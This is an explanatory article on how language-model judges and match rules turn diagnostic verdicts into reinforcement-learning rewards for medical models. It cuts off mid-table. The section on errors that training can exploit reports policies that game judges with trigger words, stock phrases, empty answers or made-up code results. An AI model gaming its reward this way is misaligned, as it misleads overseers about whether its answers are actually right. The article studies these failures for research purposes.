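Suppose the record lists pneumonia, atrial fibrillation and acute kidney injury. The model predicts community-acquired pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia, AF (atrial fibrillation) and pulmonary embolism.

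| Reference diagnosis | Matched prediction |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Community-acquired pneumonia |
| Atrial fibrillation | AF |
| Acute kidney injury | None |

Two pairs match, so precision is 2/4 = 0.50, recall is 2/3 = 0.67 and F1 is 4/7 = 0.57. "Bacterial pneumonia" also fits the first reference, but the judge has already used that reference. Without the one-to-one rule, three of the four predictions would count as correct and precision would rise to 0.75, even though the model found only two of the three diseases.

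F1 gives a missed diagnosis and an extra one equal weight. A team can weight them differently, as *TrustMed-RL* does in its training reward.

In the two checks described earlier, a second language model counted the same number of matched pairs as the judge 89.7% of the time, and a manual review did so 94% of the time. When the counts differed, they almost always differed by one pair. Even a difference of one matters, because the records contain only about 1.4 diagnoses per visit on average. For a patient with one diagnosis, the count can only be 0 or 1, so a judge that is off by one is completely wrong. Two judges can also reach the same count by matching different pairs, and comparing counts would not reveal this because the judge returns only the number.

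### How list length affects the EarlyDx scores

The main results count only diagnoses that the evidence at admission fully supported. The clinician in the table worked on a sample of 1,000 visits, using the same written records as the models. Li and colleagues trained the 4B model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, on other *EarlyDx* visits.

| | Diagnoses per visit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
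|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.78 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.43 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Clinician | 2.58 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Trained 4B model | about 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Claude found the most diagnoses but had the lowest F1. It listed an average of 5.78 diagnoses per visit, while the reference had 1.43, so even with perfect recall its precision couldn't exceed about 0.25 and its F1 couldn't exceed about 0.40. When Li and colleagues showed Claude five examples of short answers, it listed 2.76 diagnoses per visit and its F1 rose to 0.40. GPT-5.5 stayed at 0.40 with the same examples, so its lead over Claude disappeared when both models wrote shorter lists.

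Li and colleagues also measured recall using only the first few diagnoses in each list. When they counted the first five, Claude found 81% of the reference diagnoses, GPT-5.5 77% and the trained model 54%. When they counted only the first, the trained model still found 51%, because it rarely listed more than one. A hospital that wants a single working diagnosis might prefer that model, while a doctor compiling a differential would learn more from the longer lists.

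Extra diagnoses can be reasonable even when precision is low. The reference lists what the hospital billed, so a disease that a doctor rightly considered and then ruled out counts as an error. The clinician also wrote more diagnoses than the record contained, and only one in five of the clinician's diagnoses matched a fully supported reference.

The drawback of a short list is clearer for six urgent conditions, including heart attack, sepsis and stroke. The clinician identified 78% of the recorded cases, and 44% of the clinician's warnings were correct. Claude identified 85%, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. The trained model, which had the best F1 overall, identified only 54% of the cases, though 78% of its warnings were correct. In many of the cases it missed, the confirming evidence had not yet arrived. When Li and colleagues counted only fully supported diagnoses,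 the model identified 85%. But emergency doctors often have to act on a suspected heart attack or sepsis before the test results are back.

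## From verdict to training reward

Researchers can recalculate accuracy with a different cut-off after an evaluation, but in reinforcement learning they have to choose the match rule before training, because each verdict changes the model that writes the next answers.

### One training step

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same case, the judge scores each one, and a program compares each score with the rest of the group. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

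$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The training algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage. It also limits how far a single update can change the model. *TrustMed-RL* uses a version of this method with 16 cases per update and nine attempts at each case.

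Suppose a policy gives the five answers discussed earlier for a patient with tuberculous meningitis. The table uses three possible rewards. The first is binary and accepts only answers graded 4 or higher on the rubric of Nori and colleagues. The second is the grade itself, and the third is the match credit from *TrustMed-RL*.

| Answer | Binary reward | Advantage | Grade | Advantage | Match credit | Advantage |
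|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0 | −0.50 | 3 | 0 | 0.85 | +0.72 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 | −0.50 | 3 | 0 | 0.85 | +0.72 |
| Tuberculosis of the central nervous system | 1 | +2.00 | 4 | +1.58 | 0.85 | +0.72 |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* infection | 0 | −0.50 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| Cryptococcal meningitis | 0 | −0.50 | 2 | −1.58 | 0 | −1.83 |

With the binary reward, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The accepted answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2, and each rejected answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. Training discourages the true answer "meningitis" as much as the false answer "cryptococcal meningitis".

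The grades separate those two answers. "Meningitis" gets an average grade for this group, so training neither encourages nor discourages it, and discourages only the answer that names the wrong organism. With the match credits, training encourages "meningitis" just as much as "tuberculosis of the central nervous system", because both count as the right disease with a detail missing. A graded reward is more informative than a binary one only if it gives different grades to answers that differ in important ways.

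Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how far apart the rewards are. If one of nine answers earns 1.00 and the other eight earn 0.85, the best answer has an advantage of 2.83. It would have the same advantage if the other eight were completely wrong and earned 0. To limit this effect, *TrustMed-RL* never divides by less than 0.125, which would reduce the advantage to 1.07 in the first case and leave it at 2.83 in the second.

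### When every answer gets the same verdict

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is 0. The policy then learns nothing from that case, whether the judge accepted all the answers or rejected all of them.

This happens often when cases are very easy or very hard. If the judge accepts each answer with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all nine verdicts are the same is

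$$p^9 + (1-p)^9$$

The chance is 0.4% for a case that the policy gets right half the time, 39% for a case it gets right one time in ten, and 91% for a case it gets right one time in a hundred.

In the last 40 updates of *TrustMed-RL*'s main training run, 28% of the attempted diagnoses were correct, but 32% of the groups contained no correct diagnosis. If every case had been equally hard, only about 5% of groups would have had none. Some cases were evidently much harder for the policy than others, and it couldn't learn the right diagnosis for the hardest ones from its own attempts.

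A graded reward can help with such cases, because answers that all fail a cut-off may still differ in how close they come. Another solution is to choose cases on which the rewards vary. *TrustMed-RL* gives priority to these and stops using cases that the policy nearly always solves. Without the priority, accuracy on cases that earlier tests had shown to be solvable fell from 41.7% to 40.0%. But when the team switched off all the rules that choose cases by their results, accuracy was 40.9%. This drop from 41.7% is small enough to be due to chance, so the benefit is modest at best.

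Judging errors have their largest effect in groups that would otherwise have provided no training signal. If all nine answers are wrong and the judge accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of 2.83 and the others get −0.35. If all nine are right and the judge rejects one, the rejected answer gets −2.83.

### Exam questions with a model as verifier

HuatuoGPT-o1, from December 2024, was an early medical model trained on a language model's verdicts. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started with 192,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions. They removed short questions, questions without a single clear answer, and questions that three small models all answered correctly. GPT-4o rewrote the rest as open questions, producing about 40,000 with reference answers.

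GPT-4o also judged the answers, a role that Chen and colleagues call the verifier. It compared an answer with the reference and returned "true" or "false". The team first used these verdicts to collect examples. GPT-4o answered a question and revised its reasoning until the verifier accepted the answer, and the policy learned to reproduce 20,000 of these successful attempts. The policy then practised on other questions by reinforcement learning, with three possible rewards:

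- 1 if the verifier accepted the answer.
- 0.1 if the verifier rejected it.
- 0 if the policy answered without reasoning first.

The 0.1 reward makes a wrong answer with reasoning score slightly higher than any answer without it. In a group-relative method, rewards of 1 and 0.1 would give the same advantages as 1 and 0 if every answer included reasoning. Chen and colleagues instead used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second network predicts the reward and the algorithm compares the reward with that prediction. They also tried RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares answers to the same question with one another. RLOO averaged 65.7% across five sets of test questions, and PPO averaged 66.6%.

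Chen and colleagues checked 200 verdicts by hand. The verifier was right in 96.5% of those from the first stage of training and 94.5% of those from the second. A program that searched the answer for the reference wording was right in only 70.5% and 74.5%, respectively. A smaller verifier, with 8 billion parameters and trained on 20,000 verdicts, was right more than 90% of the time. These figures don't separate false accepts from false rejects.

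Rewriting an exam question can also leave the reference too broad. One question describes a man with heart failure whose heart rhythm is irregularly irregular. The reference is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", a persistent fast rhythm that starts above the heart's main pumping chambers. The irregularity points to atrial fibrillation, a specific type of supraventricular tachycardia. In the original exam, the broader term only had to be better than the other options. Without those options, a strict verifier could penalise "atrial fibrillation" for not matching the reference, even though it is the better answer.

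Reinforcement learning raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter policy from 59.8% to 63.9% on medical and biological test questions. These questions have fixed answer keys, so the verifier's leniency can't have inflated the gain. But the result doesn't show how much the policy improved at writing diagnoses in its own words.

### Rewards for seeking evidence

HuatuoGPT-o1 gets all the information at the start, whereas doctors have to decide which tests to order. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases. In the first stage, the model receives the patient's history and the microscopic findings, lists possible diseases and requests further tests. In the second, it receives test results and gives a more precise diagnosis.

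The main part of the reward depends on where the right diagnosis appears in the list. If it is at position $i$ in a list of $L$ diagnoses, the policy earns

$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and it earns 0 if the right diagnosis is missing. The setting $\tau$ controls how quickly the reward falls from one position to the next. Hua and colleagues use 0.8 in the first stage and 1.5 in the second.

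| List | Reward with $\tau$ = 0.8 | Reward with $\tau$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five diagnoses, first correct | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Five diagnoses, second correct | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Ten diagnoses, first correct | 0.71 | 0.49 |

A policy with high confidence in its first diagnosis earns the most reward by listing only that one, particularly in the second stage. The formula penalises the first few alternatives much more than later ones, so extending a list from five diagnoses to ten barely lowers the reward. The instructions separately limit the list to ten.

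The policy earns another 0.1 if the judge considers the requested tests suitable for distinguishing between the listed diseases. It loses 0.3 if a diagnosis contradicts the case or is too vague, and that diagnosis earns no credit as a match. An answer in the wrong format receives only a penalty of 0.5 for each formatting error.

The judge treats a suggestion as too vague if it matches most of the diseases that the original doctors ruled out. For example, if the doctors treating a patient with tuberculous meningitis had ruled out viral, cryptococcal and pneumococcal meningitis, the answer "meningitis" would be true but too vague, because it matches all three. This test is clear, but only 384 of the 959 cases list the ruled-out diseases.

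Hua and colleagues compared this reward with a binary one that gives 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results on 386 test cases.

| Reward | Right diagnosis in the first list | Right final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 62.4% | 31.4% |
| Graded, $\tau$ = 0.8 in both stages | 65.2% | 32.5% |
| Graded, $\tau$ = 1.5 in both stages | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| Graded, $\tau$ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% |

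The results don't show that graded rewards are better in general. With $\tau$ fixed at 1.5, the graded reward did worse than the binary one in the first stage and about the same in the second. Only the version that changed $\tau$ between stages had a clear advantage in the final diagnosis, with a 95% interval of 35.3% to 39.7%.

The last two versions differ by 6.6 percentage points in the final diagnosis, which is also hard to explain because both used the same $\tau$ at that stage. Practice with the first lists may have carried over to the second stage, or the training runs may have differed by chance. The interval accounts only for the choice of test cases, so repeating each training run would be the best way to find out.

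### From match levels to credit

*TrustMed-RL* trains a policy on much longer cases. In a typical simulated consultation, the policy makes 20 to 30 decisions. It can question the patient, order tests, consult specialists and search the medical literature before giving a diagnosis. Its reward depends first on the diagnosis and then on the evidence it gathered.

The judge pairs the diseases in the policy's answer one to one with those in the reference. Each pair earns the credit for its match level (1.00 for full, 0.85 for core and 0.50 for partial), which the ontology floor can raise. If $s$ is the total matched credit, $n$ the number of predicted diseases and $m$ the number of reference diseases, the score is

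$$u = \frac{s}{s + 0.30(n-s) + 0.70(m-s)} = \frac{s}{0.30n + 0.70m}$$

Here $n - s$ is the part of the answer that matches nothing in the reference, and $m - s$ is the part of the reference that the answer missed. Missing a disease has more than twice the weight of adding a wrong one. The formula simplifies because the two weights sum to 1.

An answer that scores at least 0.85 earns a credit of 1, or 0.5 if the ontologies strongly contradict the match. Any other answer earns 0.

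| Answer | $m$ | $n$ | $s$ | Score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right disease, wrong subtype | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 / 1.00 = 0.85 | 1 |
| Right disease and one wrong extra | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.30 = 0.77 | 0 |
| One of two reference diseases | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.70 = 0.59 | 0 |
| Both reference diseases and one wrong extra | 2 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.30 = 0.87 | 1 |

This reward is lenient about how specific a diagnosis is but strict about extra diagnoses. A policy that names the wrong subtype gets the same reward as one that names the exact disease if the judge treats the subtype as a detail. But if a policy adds one wrong alternative to the exact disease, it gets no more reward than if its answer were completely wrong.

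The strictness about extra diagnoses mainly affects patients with one disease. If the reference contains two, the policy can add one wrong diagnosis and still earn full credit, but only if its other two diagnoses are full matches. If one of them is only a core match, the score drops to 1.85 / 2.30 = 0.80 and the credit to 0.

The leniency depends on the threshold. A core match is worth 0.85, which just meets the threshold of 0.85, but with a threshold of 0.90, a wrong subtype would earn nothing when the reference is a single disease. The threshold also turns the graded scale into a nearly binary reward. In the group of answers for tuberculous meningitis, the first three would earn 1 and the last two 0. "*Mycobacterium tuberculosis* infection" would then have the same negative advantage as "cryptococcal meningitis", although their match credits differ.

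Credit also depends on how the judge counts diseases. The instructions treat a complication as a detail of the main disease unless it is an independent diagnosis. Suppose the reference is endometritis with abscess and sepsis, and the policy answers "endometritis". If the judge counts one disease with two complications, the answer is a core match and earns full credit. If it counts three diseases, the score is 1.00 / 2.40 = 0.42 and the answer earns nothing.

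*TrustMed-RL* reports an accuracy that doesn't penalize extra diagnoses, so an answer such as "tuberculous meningitis or cryptococcal meningitis" could earn no reward in training and still count as correct in the final test. If the threshold makes the policy leave out useful alternatives, the reported accuracy won't show how many wrong ones the policy also leaves out.

### Scaling the credit by the evidence

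*TrustMed-RL* then multiplies the credit by a factor that depends on how many specialist reports the policy obtained. If $d$ is the credit and $c$ is the share of the case's image records for which a specialist's report has reached the policy, the reward is

$$R = d\,(0.10 + 0.90\sqrt{c})$$

For a correct diagnosis in a case with four image records, the reward is 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with one, 0.74 with two, 0.88 with three and 1.00 with all four. The first report adds the most because of the square root. Asking for the same report again adds nothing, and neither does looking at an image without getting its report. If the case has no image records, the reward equals the credit.

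A wrong diagnosis normally earns 0, or −0.05 if the policy skipped the examinations and tests altogether, so the policy can't collect rewards just by ordering tests. Hua and colleagues, by contrast, can give their 0.1 for sensible tests even when the right disease isn't on the list. That bonus rewards a reasonable investigation that misses the diagnosis, but it relies on the judge's opinion of the tests, whereas a program can count reports.

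Counting has its own weakness, because it treats every report as equally useful. A policy that makes the right diagnosis from the first scan earns 0.55 if three other records exist, even if they would have added nothing. The factor also doesn't measure whether the policy used the evidence it obtained. Two physicians reviewed 200 consultations whose diagnoses an automatic judge had accepted, and gave 83% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for reasoning based on findings the policy had received. This is encouraging, but the review didn't compare policies trained with and without the factor.

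The factor also lets the policy learn from a group in which every diagnosis is right. Suppose one of nine consultations obtained only one of four reports and the other eight obtained all four. The first earns a reward of 0.55 and has an advantage of −2.83, so training discourages it despite the correct diagnosis. If the other eight diagnoses had been wrong, the same consultation would have had an advantage of +2.83.

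A consultation involves 20 to 30 decisions, so a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them helped. *TrustMed-RL* therefore adds a second comparison, between decisions made at similar stages of different consultations about the same case. Accuracy was 37.1% with this addition and 34.5% without it. Results varied by one to two percentage points between evaluations, so the improvement is probably real but small.

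### Judge cost, caching and failed verdicts

The judge can take up a large share of the computing power. Hua and colleagues trained for about 40 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors and reserved four of them for the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, which assessed both the diagnoses and the requested tests. In a trial where the judge assessed only the diagnoses, training took about 28 hours. A judge with 7 billion parameters needed nearly half as much computing power, but it miscounted diagnoses and made serious errors, so the team kept the larger one.

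For the final test, Hua and colleagues replaced the training judge with three others, which makes it less likely that the policy scored well only because it had learned to suit the training judge. A human expert's verdicts on 50 cases agreed with those of the three new judges at an average kappa of 0.72 for the first list and 0.65 for the final diagnosis. The expert's verdicts weren't compared with the training judge's, so these figures don't validate the judge that supplied the rewards.

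*TrustMed-RL* runs 144 consultations per update for 256 updates, or 36,864 in total. The program caches the judge's output for each consultation so that it needn't request it again. Caching by pair of diagnoses could save more requests, because several of the nine attempts at a case may end in the same answer. It would also guarantee that identical answers to a case earn the same credit. But if the judge wrongly accepted an answer, the program would reuse that error every time the policy repeated the answer.

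When the judge's output is unreadable, *TrustMed-RL* retries once. If that fails too, a program based on the ontologies decides alone, giving a credit of 1 if it finds that the two diagnoses are the same disease and 0 otherwise. This is better than automatically giving 0, which would reject a correct answer whenever the judge's output had a formatting error.

The fallback still applies a different match rule to one answer in the group. If all nine diagnoses are right but the ontologies lack the wording of the one checked by the fallback, that answer receives a reward of 0. With equal evidence in all nine consultations, its advantage is −2.83. Leaving the answer out of the comparison would avoid this error and lose only one attempt. *TrustMed-RL* records fallback verdicts separately, so the team can at least check how often they occur and whether they reject more answers than the judge does.

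## What lenient and strict judging teach the model

Random mistakes by the judge weaken the policy's signal about which answers are right. Mistakes that follow a pattern can do more harm, because the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge rewards. A match rule can also push the policy towards vague or overconfident answers, even if the judge applies it perfectly.

### Random errors

Suppose the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a right one with probability $b$, whatever the answer contains. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

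$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + p(1-a-b)$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The first term, $a$, is the same for every answer, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The second term grows with $p$ as long as $a + b$ is below 1. For example, if both error rates are 10%, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.58, and one with a 40% chance gets 0.42. The errors shrink the gap from 0.20 to 0.16, but the better answer still gets the higher reward on average. If $a + b$ is above 1, the worse answer does.

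In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues analysed a simplified model of GRPO and found the same boundary. The policy improves if $a + b$ is below 1, drifts at exactly 1, and gets worse above 1. They then trained a small model to write Python programs using deliberately corrupted verdicts, and training switched from improving the model to making it worse where the analysis predicted.

False accepts and false rejects aren't equally costly, though. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is

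$$\frac{1-a-b}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Take a hard case that the policy gets right one time in ten. The difference is 3.33 with a perfect judge, 2.95 with a judge that rejects 20% of right answers, and only 1.78 with a judge that accepts 20% of wrong ones. False accepts do more damage here because most of the answers are wrong. For an easy case that the policy gets right nine times in ten, the last two figures swap places.

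Random errors can also lower the final accuracy, although the simplified analysis predicts that they only slow learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers, the programs or models that check answers during training. In one study, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model's accuracy collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Training runs are also finite, and many penalize the model for moving too far from its original version, so a weak signal may not produce the full improvement.

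### Lymphoma or one of its subtypes

The formula for random errors assumes that the judge is equally likely to misjudge any right answer, and equally likely to misjudge any wrong one. But a match rule that accepts broader terms accepts them every time.

Suppose 90% of a group of patients with similar findings have lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Half of those patients, or 45% of the whole group, have diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a fast-growing subtype. The policy's confidence matches these percentages, and the reference diagnosis always names the subtype. The table gives the expected reward for a broad and a specific answer under three match rules.

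| Match rule | "Lymphoma" | "Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the broader term, rejects a wrong subtype | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Accepts only an exact match | 0 | 0.45 |
| Gives 0.85 for the broader term or a wrong subtype | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 | 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.833 |

The first rule rewards vagueness. "Lymphoma" is right for every patient with any form of the disease, so naming a subtype can only lose reward unless the policy is certain of it. The other two rules reward the policy for claiming a subtype that the evidence doesn't support. Under exact matching, "lymphoma" earns nothing, so even a poor guess is better. Under the third rule, a wrong subtype earns as much as the broader term, and a right one earns more. Even if only 5% of the patients had diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, naming it would earn an expected reward of 0.773, against 0.765 for "lymphoma".

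The policy can learn either habit without calculating these rewards, and both could affect patients. A wrong subtype could be especially harmful here. A doctor who reads "diffuse large B-cell lymphoma" may prepare to start chemotherapy promptly, whereas doctors often just monitor a slow-growing subtype at first.

If a panel of physicians applies the same match rule as the judge, the two could agree on every answer while the reward still favours vague answers or guesses. To predict the effect on training, a team has to work out how the rule rewards each kind of answer, including lists, since a policy could name several subtypes at once if extra diagnoses aren't penalised.

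### TrustMed-RL before and after training

*TrustMed-RL* uses the 0.85 credit from the third rule, but its threshold then turns that into full credit. Both answers in the lymphoma example would earn 0.90 if the policy had gathered the same evidence, so this reward gives the policy no reason to get the subtype right.

The results don't show any loss of detail. Before reinforcement learning, the 8B model had learned from 1,287 example consultations, most of them written by larger models.

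| | Ordinary accuracy | Strict accuracy | Strict as a share of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.3% | 6.4% | 39% |
| After learning from examples | 24.7% | 9.0% | 36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 15.3% | 41% |

After reinforcement learning, the share of accepted answers that matched the reference in every detail rose slightly. If the lenient reward had made the answers much vaguer, strict accuracy should have risen more slowly than ordinary accuracy, or fallen. The policy also obtained 73.2% of the available test findings, compared with 57.1% before, so it may have had more evidence for the details it named.

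But guessing can also raise strict accuracy. In the lymphoma example, a policy that switched from "lymphoma" to "diffuse large B-cell lymphoma" would raise its strict accuracy from 0% to 45% without learning anything about the patients. Half of the patients with lymphoma would get the wrong subtype, and the ordinary criterion would still count those answers as correct. In *TrustMed-RL*, the share of cases that were correct only under the ordinary criterion rose from 15.7% to 21.8%. The published results don't separate those answers into broader terms, wrong subtypes and answers more specific than the reference, so we can't tell whether unsupported guesses became more common.

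Training and testing also used the same scoring procedure. If the policy learned to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts, the test would count them as correct too. Two physicians reviewed 200 accepted consultations, but they rated the reasoning and the use of evidence, not whether each diagnosis matched, so their review can't show whether this happened. The team had required a score of at least 0.85 when selecting diagnostic examples for the earlier stage, so a lenient rule influenced the model before reinforcement learning began.

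A better test would be to have physicians review the final answers and count vague answers and wrong subtypes separately. The team could grade existing answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without training another model.

### Full credit for near misses

Researchers can measure the effect of a lenient verifier more precisely in arithmetic, where a program can compute the right answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with several decimal numbers. With an accurate verifier, the models improved from about 20% of answers right to about 90%. The team then repeated the training with errors deliberately added to the verifier's judgments.

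One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right number. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from. Its accuracy levelled off lower than it did with the accurate verifier.

Something similar could happen with diagnoses. Once a policy reliably names the right family of diseases, a judge that gives full credit for the family no longer distinguishes the exact diagnosis from a near miss. The comparison is imperfect because a model can always work out a sum from the numbers it is given, but a case description may not contain enough information to identify the subtype.

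Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, for example only those that were too high. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided verifier, but the results were worse, especially for one of the models, probably because the reward pushed the answers in one direction. A match rule that accepts broader terms but rejects wrong subtypes is also one-sided. A team that compared two diagnostic judges only by their false-accept rates before training could therefore choose the more harmful one.

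False rejects were less harmful in these experiments. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A diagnostic policy might learn to use an old name for a disease if the judge rejects the new one, which would be awkward for readers but wouldn't make the diagnosis wrong. But if the judge rejects every name the policy uses for a disease, the policy can't learn to diagnose it.

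### Errors that training can exploit

Near misses at least resemble the right answer, but some judges also accept wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the question. A model trained with such a judge can learn to produce whatever triggers the error.

Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that each accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was harmless and usually appeared alongside sound reasoning, the model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate verifier. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the word encouraged the model to write computer code that nobody ran and then make up the result. The damage depended on how often the model used the word before training, and on whether answers containing it tended to be right or wrong.

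By this reasoning, a lenient rule about detail is more likely to stop a diagnostic model from improving than to ruin it. Broad answers such as "lymphoma" are common from the start and usually come from reasoning that has at least found the right kind of disease. This conclusion is extrapolated from arithmetic, and nobody has confirmed it for diagnosis.

Language-model judges have similar weaknesses even when nobody builds them in. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which four judges received short, generic text instead of an answer. On average, the most easily fooled judge accepted it 80.6% of the time and the most resistant 6.0%. When a policy trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the same stock phrase. In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. These judges had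 reference answers, so a reference alone doesn't prevent the problem.

Such failures are easy to notice in a diagnostic model because an empty answer names no disease. A program can block many of them by rejecting any answer without a recognisable disease name, though this will wrongly reject some answers with unusual wording. A plausible but unsupported subtype is harder to catch because it looks like a good answer.

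The closest medical evidence in the survey comes from models trained on health questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge, but judges that didn't use the criteria still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. The stronger judge had apparently applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria themselves rewarded the wrong things. A match rule could have the same problem. If it gives a wrong subtype as much credit as a broader term, even a better judge would reward guessing.

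### The missing experiment on strictness

No published study appears to have trained two diagnostic models that differed only in how strict the match rule was. Several studies have varied other parts of the reward, but they don't show what happens when the judge becomes stricter about the diagnosis itself. *MedAction* (2026) added a reward for choosing useful tests, which raised diagnostic accuracy from 69% to as much as 77% on one set of cases and from 64% to 73% on another. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), a reward for recommending the right examinations greatly improved those recommendations but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's diagnostic accuracy only from 59.4% to 60.8%. Hua and colleagues varied how quickly the reward falls as the right diagnosis moves down the model's list.

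A fairly simple experiment could compare models trained with *TrustMed-RL*'s threshold of 0.85 and with a threshold of 0.90. For patients with one disease, the higher threshold would require a full match instead of a core match. One training run takes about 250 hours of processor time, so three runs with each threshold would take about 1,500. Physicians who didn't know which model had written each answer could then sort the diagnoses into exact matches, broader terms, wrong subtypes and subtypes that were right but unsupported by the evidence.

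Judging by the lymphoma example, the stricter threshold would lead the model to give fewer broad answers and more wrong subtypes. It might also teach the model to order the tests that identify the subtype, which would be an improvement. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the cases include those tests, so the researchers would need to report results separately for cases with and without them.

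### Remedies for random errors

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the rewards for them. Cai and colleagues replace each verdict $r$ (1 for a match and 0 for no match) with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

When both error rates are 10%, an accepted answer earns 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. On average, these match the rewards a perfect judge would give. But GRPO would cancel the correction by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so Cai and colleagues apply it after that step. They also propose a correction that needs only the false-reject rate, which a team can estimate during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to another judge. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, such corrections improved mathematics accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points in one study and by up to 6.7 in another.

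Neither correction would help much in the lymphoma example, because each applies the same formula to every verdict, whether the answer is vague or specific. Wrong references also limit what the corrections can do. In a study covered by the survey, researchers trained a model with wrong reference answers drawn from its own mistakes, and the second correction failed even with the true error rates. A diagnostic team would do better to check doubtful references against the original case reports, although this takes clinicians' time.

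Asking the judge several times and averaging its scores has a similar limit. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model compared successful and failed attempts at computer tasks, and its accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.4% with 16. Averaging can remove some random variation, but a judge instructed to accept broader terms will do so in every evaluation.

### Setting the credit for a broader answer

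A graded reward can discourage both vagueness and guessing if a broader term earns less than the right subtype but more than a wrong one. Let $g$ be the credit for the broader term and $w$ the credit for a wrong subtype. The right subtype earns 1. If $P$ is the probability of the broader disease and $q$ the probability of the subtype, naming the subtype earns more when

$$q + w(P-q) > gP, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{q}{P} > \frac{g-w}{1-w}$$

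The left side of the second inequality is the policy's confidence in the subtype, assuming the patient has the broader disease. In the lymphoma example, it is 0.45 / 0.90 = 50%. The right side is the confidence above which naming the subtype has a higher expected reward than naming only the broader disease.

| Credit for the broader term | Credit for a wrong subtype | Naming the subtype pays above |
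|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | Never, even when certain |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% |

A team could choose the level to suit the clinical decision. It might require 90% confidence where a wrong subtype would lead to dangerous treatment, and less where doctors will confirm the subtype anyway. With either of the 70% settings, the policy in the example would do better to answer "lymphoma". If a biopsy then raised its confidence in the subtype to 80%, it would do better to name the subtype.

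Graded scoring requires a judge that can reliably distinguish broader terms from wrong subtypes, and language models often disagree about the level of detail. An ontology can help only if the program can lower scores as well as raise them. The team also has to avoid a threshold that gives different grades the same reward.

### Rewarding only supported detail

The formula uses confidence averaged over many cases. A judge that sees the case can instead check whether the evidence supports the detail in each answer. *MedUPS* (2026), which trains models on uncommon medical cases, comes close to this. Its judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on four criteria, which are correctness, level of detail, support from the case, and completeness. The reward is

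$$R = \frac{3s_{\text{correct}} + s_{\text{specific}} + 2s_{\text{grounded}} + s_{\text{complete}}}{14}$$

An answer loses points for specificity if it is vaguer or more detailed than the reference. The table applies the formula to a patient with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma. The grades are illustrative, and another judge might choose different ones.

| Answer | Correct | Specific | Grounded | Complete | Reward |
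|---|---|---|---|---|---|
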